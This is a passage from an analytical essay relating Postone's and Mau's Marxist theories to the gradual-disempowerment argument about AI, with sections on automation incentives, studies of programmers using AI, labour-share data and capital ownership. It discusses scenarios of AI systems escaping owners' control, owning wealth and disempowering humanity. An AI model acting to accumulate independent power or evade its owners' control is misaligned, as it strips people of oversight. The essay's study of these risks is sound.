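The temptation to replace workers grows with the number of firms. If there were ten, each would bear only £3.50 of the £35 that replacing a worker costs the industry, whereas a monopolist would bear all of it and would keep the worker. Better AI makes the problem worse, because each firm hopes to win sales from the others by automating further, and the gains cancel out once they have all done it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. It is essentially Postone's treadmill, but they derive it without a theory of value.

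Unlike Postone and Mau, they also work out which remedies would help. In the model, a universal basic income and a tax on profits do not change the incentive to automate. A tax on each automated task removes the excess automation if it equals the loss the firm imposes on others. In the example, a tax of £17.50 would turn the firm's gain of £2.50 into a loss of £15. All of this depends on displaced workers earning less than before. If they moved to better-paid jobs, the model would predict too little automation.

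The model and Mau's theory do differ on owners. In the model, owners lose along with workers, so an industry association would have a reason to ask for the tax. Mau thinks owners as a class gain from competition, so we would expect them to oppose the tax. A reasonable test would be to watch which side industry associations take.

### What the game leaves out

Real insurers choose more than once. If the two insurers faced the same decision every year, each could threaten to delegate permanently as soon as the other did. Breaking the arrangement would gain an insurer 4 in the first year and cost it 4 in every later year. Both would therefore keep human review as long as they valued a pound of next year's profit at more than 50p today. Such arrangements are easier with few players, since each can see what the others do. This supports the doubt in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the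 dozens of people in charge of the leading companies and states would compete so hard that they lost their own power.

Lost skills make truces between competitors much more fragile. Two shops in a price war can raise their prices again next month, but an insurer that has dismissed its assessors can't restore human review when its rival proposes a truce, so one lapse may be permanent. In the standard repeated game, the choices stay the same from round to round. Mau's account of real subsumption improves on this by describing how each round changes the choices available in the next.

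Non-Marxist economists have noticed this too. They speak of path dependence when early choices make some later ones much more expensive. In 1985 the economist Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which typists learned because offices had it and offices bought because typists knew it. The insurers are in the same position. They buy software because there are no assessors, and nobody trains as an assessor because insurers buy software.

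The theories differ from much of the economics of path dependence in predicting a direction. In many economic accounts, a small early accident decides the outcome, and a different keyboard layout could have become standard. Mau expects lock-in to mostly favour work that people can't do without the firm that organises it. The AI argument also needs a direction, because accidents that sometimes favoured people and sometimes machines would not add up to disempowerment. Economists can partly explain the direction too, since firms have most reason to invent machines that save whatever is expensive, which in rich countries is often labour.

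The game also doesn't explain why an insurer cannot accept a profit of 2 and stay in business. Postone and Mau would answer that its money is capital, which investors will move to wherever it grows faster, and that an insurer without capital can't cover its claims. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that competition selects the firms that make profits, whatever their managers intended, and this explains the pressure nearly as well. Mau's account of propertylessness explains why so much depends on selling, but the AI argument can take that as given.

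Game theory usually takes the players as they are, whereas Marxists have studied how work changes the people who do it. *Labor, Capital, and Machine* (Qin and Cheon, 2026) reviews this research. The sociologist Michael Burawoy found that workers in a machine shop made a game of beating their output quotas and outpacing one another. They enjoyed it, and by playing along they consented to a system that profited from their extra effort. Harry Braverman argued that managers keep the planning of work for themselves and leave workers to carry it out. Managers could in turn hand over the planning to AI.

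Something similar could happen at the insurer. It would promote managers who cut the cost of each claim, and after ten years perhaps nobody on the board would ever have assessed a claim. The board might then honestly conclude that human review is not worth paying for. Institutional economists, who study how laws and customs shape behaviour, make a version of this point. Douglass North said in his Nobel lecture that a society that rewards piracy will get organisations that are good at piracy.

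Economics covers each mechanism fairly well, though not always in the same model. The more important difference appears if we change the payoffs in the game so that each insurer earns 12 when both delegate, because AI has made claims so cheap to handle. Delegating is still the better choice whatever the other insurer does, but both now end up richer, and most economists would see nothing to correct. Yet the assessors still leave, the board still can't bring them back, and customers still have nobody to argue with. Relative disempowerment is a loss of this kind. Postone and Mau can describe it as a loss because they ask what people have come to depend on and whether they can change it.

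An economist could reply that people value human control, so it belongs in the payoffs. Economists have also studied the value of keeping a choice open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that it can make sense to postpone an irreversible project, such as flooding a valley, because people may later learn more about what they would lose. This describes the board's regret well. But their argument is advice for someone who decides what happens to the valley, and nobody decides whether an industry will keep its assessors. The theories therefore add rather little to our understanding of why firms delegate, and more to our understanding of what people lose when they do.

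### States and culture

Mau's term, "mute compulsion", fits only one of the three systems in the AI argument. Firms are subject to it through their sales, but a ministry that decides benefit claims won't lose claimants to a rival if it is slow. States do compete for investment and military strength, but that pressure is often much weaker. A government can fall behind for decades without being replaced, as North Korea's has.

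Governments can still lose skills much as the insurer did. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, imagines governments that let AI direct their attention to whatever crisis is most visible. Analysts who could foresee slower problems move to emergency work or leave, until nobody can rebuild what they did. In Sahoo's simulation, the loss of human capacity becomes irreversible within 15 to 20 years. Procedures for contesting decisions, combined with guaranteed attention for the most important issues, delay this to between 25 and 35 years. These dates depend on the simulation's assumptions and are not much use as forecasts. The mechanism is plausible, though, and it does not require competition between firms. Many kinds of institutions may lose the ability to do what they delegate, in which case real subsumption would be the capitalist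 version of a more general problem.

Culture is the part of the AI argument that fits Mau's idea of economic power least well. If listeners come to prefer songs made by AI, musicians may lose their living, which is a familiar kind of economic power. But the listeners don't depend on the new songs for a living and could go back to their old records. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI will change what people want, which in Mau's scheme is ideology. A state's power to police its citizens is violence. The AI argument therefore involves all three of Mau's forms of power. He says that they strengthen one another but gives only a few examples of how, so his theory is least developed where the AI argument relies on feedback between systems.

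Mau's general definition of economic power mentions only the material conditions of social life, not firms or profit, so the term could be stretched to cover arrangements that protect human control. Mau ends his 2021 article by asking whether a communist society could build its own relations into its surroundings so that class society could never return. People who wanted to keep human judgement in insurance could try the same method. If a law required a licensed assessor to sign every refusal, insurers would need trainees, and the profession would have an interest in defending the law. But if the term covers every arrangement that is hard to undo, it no longer explains why human control declines.

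### What would count against the claim

A critic can fairly ask whether any evidence could show the claim to be wrong. Its defenders can say that firms that delegate were compelled to, and that firms that don't are held back only because AI is not good enough yet. The second answer is easy to give because, as Jedlička notes, the gradual scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, that AI will keep improving without interruption.

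The claim needs to be testable. One version is that, once AI can do a job about as well as people and more cheaply, firms that keep people in the job will fall behind competitors, and firms that replaced them will be unable to go back to employing people.

Firms that refused to delegate for years without losing customers or profits would be evidence against the first part. Insurers publish their premiums and profits, so researchers could compare those that kept human review with those that did not. The claim would be false for insurance if, five years after most of the industry had delegated, the insurers that refused had kept their share of customers and made similar profits without subsidies or special legal protection. The survival of a few firms in an expensive niche would not be enough to refute it. Swiss makers of mechanical watches survived competition from cheap quartz watches by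 selling luxury watches, but the Swiss industry lost roughly two thirds of its jobs between 1970 and the mid-1980s.

Evidence of firms easily going back to human workers would count against the second part. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cutting costs had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. This is a counterexample, though perhaps the reversal was easy because a new customer-service agent needs only weeks of training, while a claims assessor needs years. If the theory is right, reversals should be rarer in jobs that need longer training.

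Counting how many people use AI does not test the claim. According to *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, people who use AI to write all of their code are not necessarily disempowered, and many will think the AI is doing valuable work for them. It suggests combining figures on use with other evidence, such as interviews with users. Figures on firms need the same caution, since an insurer may delegate to AI because its rivals have left it no choice, or because the software is better and its customers are happier.

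### Two studies of programmers

Some of the best evidence so far comes from software, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told the developers to double their output within a year using AI. The measure was pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally check before accepting them.

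The company reached the target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. Very little changed on the date of the order. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more. To rule out other changes at the company, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. They cautiously estimate that AI raised a developer's output by about half. The typical pull request also grew, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

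The most interesting result for the AI argument is that people in effect lost part of their role in checking code because the company wanted more code, although this change was not part of the target. The company produced about three times as many pull requests, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this would not reveal damage that takes longer to appear.

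This looks like the early years of the insurer, but it does not show that the market compelled the company. The study covers one company and not its rivals, so it can't tell us whether the company would have lost ground by refusing. The pressure on the developers also came from an identifiable person. A named executive had given the order, and most of those who took up the main AI tool did so in the wave that followed. He et al. also mention that Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI tools. In both cases an employer used its authority, perhaps under pressure from competitors. The company in the study also still had its reviewers at the end, so it could probably have gone back to human review.

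In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from simple autocomplete to agents that work on their own, developers recorded 180 per cent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions. They think the later stages were held up because people still had to review the code and prepare it for release.

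They also examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow in any of the four. This is roughly what a treadmill would look like, with developers producing more and more for an audience of constant size. The same pattern would appear if the additional apps were poor or users had not found them yet, and the researchers cannot tell which explanation is right.

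The study is somewhat reassuring about human influence for now, because the industry still needs people to review and release its products. But firms gain most by removing people from the stages where they slow everything down, and the company that He and colleagues studied did partly replace human review. Demirer and colleagues cannot show whether other firms will have to follow, because many projects on GitHub are not for sale and the study measures what adopters produced, not what happened to developers or firms that refused.

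To observe compulsion, researchers would have to follow competing firms in one market for several years, including some that adopted AI and some that declined to. They would need to record which firms kept their customers and investors, and what happened when adopters tried to stop using AI.

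## What becomes of the theories if capital no longer needs human labour

In both theories, capital has power over people because it uses their work. A mill owner needs weavers to run the looms and the weavers need wages to live, so they depend on each other, though unequally. Gradual disempowerment starts when the owner no longer needs the weavers but they still need wages.

Marx's account of machinery assumes that capital still employs workers. As Pasquinelli (2026) notes in *Vectors for Workers*, *Capital* presents machines as a means of producing relative surplus value, the extra surplus that employers gain when workers' necessities take less labour to make. Cheaper bread raises profits in this way only if employers still pay wages to the people who buy it.

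### Superfluous work and superfluous people

Postone expected the need for labour to shrink, but not to vanish while capitalism lasted. Competition pushes producers to use more science and machinery, so the quantity of goods depends less and less on how many hours people work. Value still depends only on those hours, so Postone calls it increasingly "anachronistic", a form of wealth that suited an earlier way of producing but that capitalism cannot give up.

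Marx used arithmetic to show why. If 24 workers each give their employer one hour of surplus labour a day, the employer gets 24 hours. If machines allow two workers to do the same job, those two could supply 24 surplus hours in twelve-hour days only if none of their work went towards their own living. Machinery raises the surplus from each worker but cuts the number of workers, and eventually the loss in numbers outweighs the gain per worker. This limit applies to the economy as a whole. The first firm to automate does not run into it, because it is taking sales from its rivals.

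Postone saw an opportunity in this. A society that needs little labour could let everyone work much less, and the working class could abolish itself instead of taking power. But people still have to sell their labour to live, so when society needs less work, employers no longer need some of the workers. If a town needed only half as much baking, every baker could take the afternoon off, but in a labour market it is more likely that half the bakers would lose their jobs and the rest would keep working full days. Postone points to the growing numbers of underemployed, permanently unemployed and insecurely employed people, and he thinks this could end in disaster.

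He also suggests, more tentatively, that the growth of debt since the 1970s belongs to the same process. Lenders expect future production to cover their loans. If surplus value is stagnating, they must treat more and more things as future income, from mortgages to infrastructure. Postone compares this to an autoimmune disease, since the search for wealth feeds on society and nature. However, American companies' profits have taken a larger share of national income since about 2010 than in most of the post-war decades. Postone could answer that profits in money are not the same as surplus value, but then it is hard to see what evidence would show that surplus value has stagnated.

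His theory therefore fits an economy that is shedding workers better than one that has none, because only people who work have to keep up with the pace that competition sets.

### What cannot be deduced

Mau is more cautious about where capitalism is heading. He accepts that employers use the threat of unemployment to discipline workers. But he agrees with Heinrich and others that Marx relied on "questionable assumptions" when he claimed that the surplus population must grow in the long run.

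Machines displace workers while growing businesses hire them, and the concept of capital does not determine which effect will be larger. If a new loom doubles each weaver's output, a mill needs half as many weavers to make the same amount of cloth. But if cheaper cloth then triples the mill's sales, it needs 50 per cent more weavers than it had at the start. British cotton factories kept adding workers for decades while handloom weavers were losing their livelihoods. American farms employed about 40 per cent of the workforce in 1900 and now employ less than 2 per cent, yet most people who left farming, or their children, found other jobs.

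Mau adds that Marx's prediction may still come true, but that nobody can derive it from the features that all capitalist societies share. Anyone who uses Mau's theory to support the AI argument therefore can't claim that capital is bound to make people superfluous. They have to show that AI differs from the loom, presumably because it could also do the new jobs that growth creates.

AI would also change how unemployment works as a threat. An unemployed assessor puts pressure on an employed one only if the insurer might hire them as a replacement. If the insurer would rather run another copy of its software, the unemployed assessor is no longer even a rival for the job.

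### Evidence so far

Labour's share of income is the usual official measure of how much of the economy's output goes to people for their work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it for businesses outside farming by adding employees' pay and benefits to an estimate of what self-employed people earn by working, then dividing by the value of output. The share was above 60 per cent for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By late 2025 it was about 54 per cent, the lowest since the series began in 1947.

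Most of that fall came between 2000 and the early 2010s, long before firms had AI systems that could write a report. It was also partly specific to the United States. In 2020 the economists Germán Gutiérrez and Sophie Piton left out housing and treated self-employment consistently across countries, and found that labour's share had been fairly stable in most other advanced economies. A more basic limitation of the measure is that labour's share can fall even when firms need their staff as much as before, for example when a firm doubles its profits without dismissing anybody.

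In *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than 80 per cent said that AI had not affected their firm's employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three, but managers may be poor at predicting how quickly AI will improve.

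*Labor Market Impacts of AI* (2026), by Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic, used household survey data to compare American workers by how often people give their tasks to AI. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the more exposed workers since late 2022, but tentative signs that young people were finding fewer jobs in exposed occupations. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen had found a stronger effect using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Together with the fall in advertisements for junior claims adjusters, these findings suggest that firms first stop recruiting beginners and only later, if at all, dismiss experienced staff.

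The Remote Labor Index measures what AI can do, not how firms have used it. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Evaluators compare an AI agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

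A sixteenfold rise in 13 months makes it much easier to imagine employers who can do without people. It also makes the employment studies less reassuring, because they mostly cover years when AI could do very little of this work. But the index leaves out physical work and projects that require dealing with the client, and it does not measure whether anyone stopped hiring freelancers. A steep fall in orders over the next year or two would be much better evidence that businesses no longer need freelancers.

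### Whether machines can make value

If only human labour creates value, an economy that no longer needed workers would have plenty of goods but no value. It would have no capital in Marx's sense, and the domination Postone describes would end. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift*, an article by a British socialist group, defends the premise that only human labour creates value. It argues that robots are what Marx called dead labour, the stored result of past work, and that only living labour can produce surplus value.

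Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, tests this idea with a thought experiment. A taxi driver sits in a closed box, so passengers can speak to the driver but cannot see who is inside. The company replaces the driver with a robot that costs exactly as much to make and maintain as the driver earned in wages. The robot follows the same routes and collects the same fares, so the company's profit is unchanged. If the profit previously came from the driver's unpaid labour, it now seems to come from the robot's labour.

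Marxists often reply that value is a social relation among people. Wright, who wants to defend Marx, calls this reply dogmatic because it repeats the theory that the experiment challenges. It also invites the objection that labour is just one unit of account among many, since an economist could equally well calculate surplus oil or surplus corn. Wright is also dissatisfied with the reply that every society has to distribute its working time among different tasks, which is true but does not show that labour is the only cause of profit.

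A better reply for a single company is that, in Marx's theory, competition shares out the total surplus value among firms, so a company with no workers can profit from the labour of people employed elsewhere. The robot taxis would then show only that profits do not stay where workers produce them. This reply fails once every firm has replaced its workers, because there is no labour left to profit from.

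In 1898 the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev described an economy in which machines make machines without human labour, and argued that it could still yield a profit. If 100 robots wear out over a year but build 110 new ones in that time, their owners end the year with 10 more robots, although nobody has worked. In 1905 the Ukrainian economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky imagined a capitalist economy with only one worker left and argued that accumulation could continue undisturbed.

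A defender of Marx can consistently say that the 10 additional robots are material wealth and not value, but this makes the claim true by definition. The owners can still sell the robots, and can still lose their businesses to a competitor whose robots build 120.

Wright's own defence is that people can change the level of profits by working harder or inventing cheaper ways of making things, which machines generally cannot do. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) objects that Marx never explained value by human creativity, and that in his *Critique of the Gotha Programme* he rejected the idea that labour has a "supernatural creative power". The objection is right about Marx. Wright also weakens his defence by accepting that engineers could in principle reproduce every human ability, since labour would then be special only until they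 did. AI systems that write software are already helping to find cheaper ways of making things.

*Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff, takes seriously the possibility that capital could outlast its need for people. According to Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), they criticise both left-wing writers who cite the hidden workers cleaning data and monitoring systems to play down what AI can do, and those who expect automation to lead out of capitalism. They compare AI to the railways of the nineteenth century, as infrastructure that may eventually give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". If machines came to match general human intelligence, humanity might be "outdated hardware" for capital. A synopsis on the bookseller Powell's website adds that only a communist revolution could avoid such a future.

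Marx's definitions suggest that machines would have to sell their own ability to work to take the place of labour in the full sense. A plough horse works, but it doesn't sell its ability to work, and its owner pays for its feed. An AI system owned by a company is in the same position. An AI system that owned itself, paid for its own computing power and had to find customers to keep running would be much closer to Marx's wage labourer. Capital would then have a new working class, which would be subject to Postone's treadmill.

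The treadmill could also go on without human workers. The weaver's yard of cloth fell to 50p because everyone could make it in half the time. Between two fully automated mills, the price would depend on energy, materials and machine time, and the mill that used more of them would still lose its customers. Competition would still push all the mills in a direction nobody had chosen. So the claim that full automation ends capital may be correct in Marx's vocabulary and offer no comfort, since people would leave the treadmill only by losing their place on it.

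### Commodities that take themselves to market

Capital needs people to trade as well as to produce. Marx says in *Capital Volume One* that commodities cannot go to market by themselves, so we have to look to their "guardians", who are also their owners. Mau relies on this point when he denies that capital is a subject.

Marx describes commodities as needing human guardians to take them to market and state their prices. Kjøsen (2013), in *Human Material in the Communication of Capital*, notes that machines have already taken over much of this work. Container freight now handles much of the transport, and barcodes and radio tags do much of the communicating, mostly with other machines. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell securities within microseconds, with little human involvement. Kjøsen treats people as another medium that capital passes through, like a cable, and speculates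 that capital might eventually do without them. The paper assumes, for the sake of argument, that production and exploitation run without interruption, so it is a thought experiment about trade and not a prediction.

AI agents could take over the guardian's decisions as well as the work of carrying goods to market. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, cites an example from Hadfield and Koh in which a user tells an agent to set up a web store with $100,000 and earn $1,000,000. Marx distinguished between selling in order to buy, as when a baker sells bread to get shoes, and buying in order to sell for more. The baker stops once she has the shoes. The user's instruction fits the second pattern, because the goal is a larger sum of money rather than a product that anyone wants.

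Shopping agents, by contrast, work for people like the baker. According to the newsletter article *Buyer beware*, the payments company Stripe described five levels of AI shopping in a recent annual letter. At the lowest levels, chatbots fill in web forms and help people find products. At the fourth, people let the software decide whether to buy, and at the fifth, goods arrive before the customer has asked for them. Stripe placed current AI shopping between the first and second levels. The company would profit from the higher levels, so its account of where shopping is heading is partly advertising. Even at the fifth level, the purchases would be for somebody's use.

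AI agents that only have to make money could trade with one another. If most trade were of this kind, Mau could no longer say that capital needs people to buy and sell in every cycle. His other objection would still hold, since capital would still be unable to stop pursuing more value. Capital would also be harder to describe as an emergent property of relations among people, because most of the relations would be among programs.

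But software cannot simply take over another role that Marx gives the guardians, which is to deal with each other as persons and agree to the exchange. An agent can find a supplier, haggle and pay, but under current law the contract binds the person or company using the agent, and software cannot own anything. Even an economy run by agents would therefore depend on people recognising and enforcing one another's property. People could stop doing this or do it differently, so the arrangement would still meet the condition that separates domination from a drought. It would fail that condition only if machines also took over the courts and the police.

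Marx added that commodities cannot resist people, and that an owner can use force if they are not docile. AI agents are also commodities, which companies rent out by the month, and one of the main questions in AI safety is whether they will remain docile.

### Whether owning capital would protect people

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2025) argues that owning capital would not keep people in power, even if machines did everything else and owners could live off the returns. Millidge uses Duvenaud's example of the landed aristocracy, which could have paid for the new factories and railways but still lost its dominance, in many countries without violence, and gives five reasons for the decline.

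1. The kind of capital that mattered changed from land to factories, railways and mines. Under AI it might change again, to computing power or to AI systems themselves.
2. Owners cannot easily invest in everything. Much of the growth comes from new firms, and many industrialists began with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in.
3. Owners cannot charge every customer the most that customer would pay. Landlords came close with tenant farmers, because they knew what a field could yield. They had little idea what a factory on the same field might earn, so the industrialist kept much of the gain.
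4. Small losses compound when growth is fast. If newcomers take 1 per cent of the wealth in each round of growth, the original owners' share falls by half after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half each time, it falls below 1 per cent after seven.
5. Shareholders have little control over managers, who know the business better and have more at stake in it. AI managers would also think faster and coordinate better than the people who owned the shares.

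Millidge expects people to become much richer even as their share shrinks, and thinks their political power may last longer than their economic power. This relative disempowerment could take decades or centuries.

The argument about compounding is weaker than its arithmetic suggests, because humanity's share can fall only if AI systems keep wealth of their own. In the Industrial Revolution the newcomers were people, so humanity as a whole owned everything both before and after. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to people. If they do earn wages, their numbers can grow so quickly that their pay may fall to what it costs to run them, and governments could tax that pay at more than 50 per cent. He also sees no reason why competition would force anyone to let an AI system own property, since people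 could let AI invest their money without oversight and still keep the proceeds.

Davidson has the stronger argument here as long as the law stays as it is and AI systems do what their owners want. One reader of Millidge's essay imagined aristocrats who owned half the capital and commanded perfect loyalty. Half of the industrialists and half of the workers would have devoted themselves to making the aristocrats richer, and the aristocrats would hardly have declined. Millidge proposes that people prevent AI systems from supporting themselves independently, and says that firms have little reason to build self-supporting systems anyway. Another reader doubted that, because an employee who can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one who cannot.

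Even a perfectly loyal AI would leave the problem that Postone and Mau describe. Suppose an heiress owns an automated freight company and her AI manager always obeys her. She tells it to keep the company growing as fast as its rivals, and it does. If she then tells it to protect a marsh or reopen the depot in her home town, it will obey, but the company will fall behind. Her fortune is safe only as long as she wants what competition requires. The owner Davidson describes, who lets AI make as much money as possible without checking in, keeps the money by giving up every other decision.

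The heiress could still pay for the marsh out of her returns, and if most owners wanted to protect marshes, they could ask for a law. Davidson thinks the few people in charge of the leading states and companies would cooperate. In that case, they would rely on politics to protect them rather than on their shares.

Most people would not be in the heiress's position. Davidson himself says that only a small fraction of humans would have significant capital income, and that economic power would probably become concentrated among them. In the United States, the poorer half of households own about 1 per cent of company shares. A public dividend could spread the returns more widely, but it would make people much more dependent on the state. Someone who loses her savings today can usually earn a living, which would be impossible if nobody hired people.

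### Dependence without employment

People who own nothing and can't find work still have no access to land, tools or food except through the market or the state. Mau's word "proletarian" covers them, since it means propertyless. He doesn't apply it to an economy without jobs, but it follows that capital's power over people need not weaken when they lose their jobs, because they still need an income and no longer have the bargaining power their labour gave them.

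Marx contrasted the free worker with the slave, whose existence is guaranteed though it does not belong to him. Slave owners who let their slaves starve lost valuable property. An employer has no such reason to keep a dismissed worker alive, and until now she has been protected because another employer would probably need her. Duvenaud expects the neglect of people to begin with education. He told 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind Wiblin's podcast, that investors will ask why they should put money into people when machines offer a better return.

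*Capital* describes an early case of an owner who no longer needed the people on her land. Between 1814 and 1820, by Marx's count, the Countess of Sutherland's estate in the Scottish Highlands removed about 15,000 inhabitants to make room for sheep. It moved them to some 6,000 acres of waste land on the coast, about two acres a family, and charged them rent. They depended on her at least as much as before, although she had much less use for them. This was personal domination, since everyone knew who had ordered it, but it shows that an owner can stop needing people and still keep power over them.

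It is less clear whether the impersonal version would still be power in Mau's sense. He defines power as making people do certain things, and a fully automated economy would not need them to do anything. On that definition, mute compulsion would end with the last job, even if people depended on the economy more than ever. The impersonal version would count as power only if the definition included the ability to shape what people can do, as the landowner's fence did when it stopped the villagers from keeping a cow. That extension is reasonable, because Mau already says that economic power works on people's surroundings. But it drops his explanation of why capital exercises power over people at all.

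Countries that live on oil suggest how such dependence can turn out, because oil earns a lot of money with few workers. Equatorial Guinea began producing large amounts in the 1990s under a president who had ruled since 1979, and much of its population stayed poor. Norway found oil in 1969, when it already had strong unions and a long-established parliament, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund whose spending parliament controls. Norwegians depend on the fund without being at anyone's mercy. But most of them also have jobs outside the oil industry, so the Norwegian state still needs their work and taxes.

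## Whether "no one is in control" hides the people who are

Mau argues that in an economic crisis "no one is in control" and power has no centre. This is nearly the opposite of Lenin's claim, which Mau quotes, that "some hundreds of kings of finance" reign over capitalist society. If Mau is right, nobody can hold those financiers to account. One objection is that people who gain from an arrangement have good reason to encourage the belief that no one controls it. A chief executive who closes a profitable plant usually blames the market, and a theory in which the market rules everyone seems to support that excuse.

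### Whether class or value comes first

Marxists have raised this objection to Postone. In the title of a 2004 article, Werner Bonefeld, a political theorist at the University of York, called Postone's attempt to banish class antagonism from the critique of political economy "courageous but unsuccessful". He repeats the charge in *Critical Theory and the Critique of Antisemitism*, arguing that Postone takes the political out of political economy and drifts towards a theory of systems.

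Bonefeld starts from the formula for capital, money that becomes more money. In Marx's yarn example, 27 shillings become 30 only because a spinner who owns no spindles works six hours beyond the time needed to cover the wage. The conflict between those who buy labour and those who sell it is therefore already part of the formula. In *Negative dialectics and critique of economic objectivity*, he likewise looks for the explanation of economic abstractions in the class division of society.

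Postone thought that strikers were improving their position as workers within capitalism. In a passage from his 1993 book, quoted by Workers' Liberty, he calls such struggles "a powerful force in the democratisation and humanisation of capitalism" but denies that a workers' victory would bring socialism. If Bonefeld is right, strikers are instead disputing the relation that value depends on, whether or not they see it that way.

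But Bonefeld thinks it is not enough to criticise capitalists for their appetite for profit or bankers for chasing money, and he quotes Marx's warning against holding individuals responsible for relations that have formed them. He also holds that economic forces have no will of their own and prevail only through what people do. So he wants to keep class conflict in view without blaming individual capitalists.

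Mau takes a middle position. He argues that value can rule owners as well as workers only where owners already rule the propertyless. Following Marx, he adds that workers experience the power of value through the capitalist. For example, when the price of cloth falls, a weaver in a mill finds out when an overseer tells her to work faster.

Mau's position is the most useful of the three here because it separates two things that "no one is in control" conflates. Nobody sets the price of cloth, but people do decide whether an employer may sack strikers and how much support unemployed people receive, and owners work hard to influence those decisions. In 1947 the National Association of Manufacturers campaigned for the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted American unions, and Congress passed it over President Truman's veto. If the power of a price depends on what people stand to lose by it, as it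 did in the glove factory, then identifiable people helped determine how much power it has.

### The search for a hidden ruler

Postone worried about the opposite mistake. In his 1986 essay *Anti-Semitism and National Socialism*, he argues that modern antisemitism, which he dates to the late nineteenth century, differs from other forms of racism in the kind of power it attributes to its victims. Racists usually imagine that people they consider inferior have physical or sexual power, whereas antisemites imagined that Jews had an immense, intangible and international power that worked behind the scenes. He describes a Nazi poster in which a fat John Bull threatens an honest German worker from the west and a Bolshevik commissar threatens him from the east. A Jew peers over the edge of the globe, holding the strings of both.

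Postone notices that the power antisemites attribute to Jews is abstract, mobile and impossible to see directly, like value in Marx's theory. Industrialisation had subjected people to forces they did not understand, and antisemites personified those forces as Jews.

Postone tries to explain why the Nazis attacked banks but admired factories. Every commodity is both a useful thing and a bearer of value, he argues, but people see a coat as merely useful and only money as abstract. Capitalism then seems to consist of money and finance, while machines and manual work seem natural and healthy. This allowed the Nazis to glorify industry while claiming to revolt against capitalism. He thinks they targeted Jews partly because Europeans had long associated Jews with money, and partly because Jews had recently gained civil rights and become prominent in the professions, journalism and retail.

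*Abstraction and obfuscation* (Demarty, 2022) reviews *Anti-Postone*, in which the German writer Michael Sommer disputes this analysis. Sommer objects that the analysis explains the image of the Jew as a cunning financier but not the equally common images of Jews as carriers of disease or sexual predators. He also quotes antisemitic writers who openly supported capitalism and saw socialist workers as tools of an imagined Jewish plot.

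Sommer also objects to the theory's political effects. In May 2013 protesters in Frankfurt marched against the austerity that Europe was imposing on its poorer members, under the slogan "Break the rule of banks and corporations!" On a Hamburg radio panel, a speaker claimed that such talk of wicked bankers always ends up being about the wicked Jew. Demarty concludes that Postone's German followers have used his theory to defend capital against anyone who protests.

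That is a serious charge against the followers, but misuse does not make a theory false. Sommer's historical objection is stronger. Everyone in an industrial country lived with money and commodities, but only some became antisemites, so the way capitalism appears cannot be the whole explanation. Postone partly concedes this, since he relies on Europe's long history of antisemitism and says he is not explaining why the Nazis succeeded in Germany in particular. The objection does not refute his more modest claim that people who sense a power but see no one holding it may invent a holder. Even Bonefeld agrees that antisemitism personifies economic forces.

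The Frankfurt protesters could name the banks and the measures they objected to. A conspiracy theorist starts with a group and blames it for whatever goes wrong, so nothing the group does could count as evidence of its innocence. A critic who can point to a decision, the people who made it and an alternative they had is making a claim that others can check. Asking why a particular board dropped a particular promise is quite different from claiming that the heads of AI companies secretly intend to make humanity superfluous, which is closer to conspiracy theory.

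### A few people in power, or nobody

Writers on AI risk disagree about whether anyone would end up in control. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how nearly all the world's power could pass to one country, one company or even one person. Military seizure is one route. A head start could also be enough if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose an economy doubles in eight years, then four, then two, then one. A country that starts a year ahead of an otherwise identical rival is about 9 per cent larger at first. Fourteen years later it is twice as large as its rival, though still only a year ahead.

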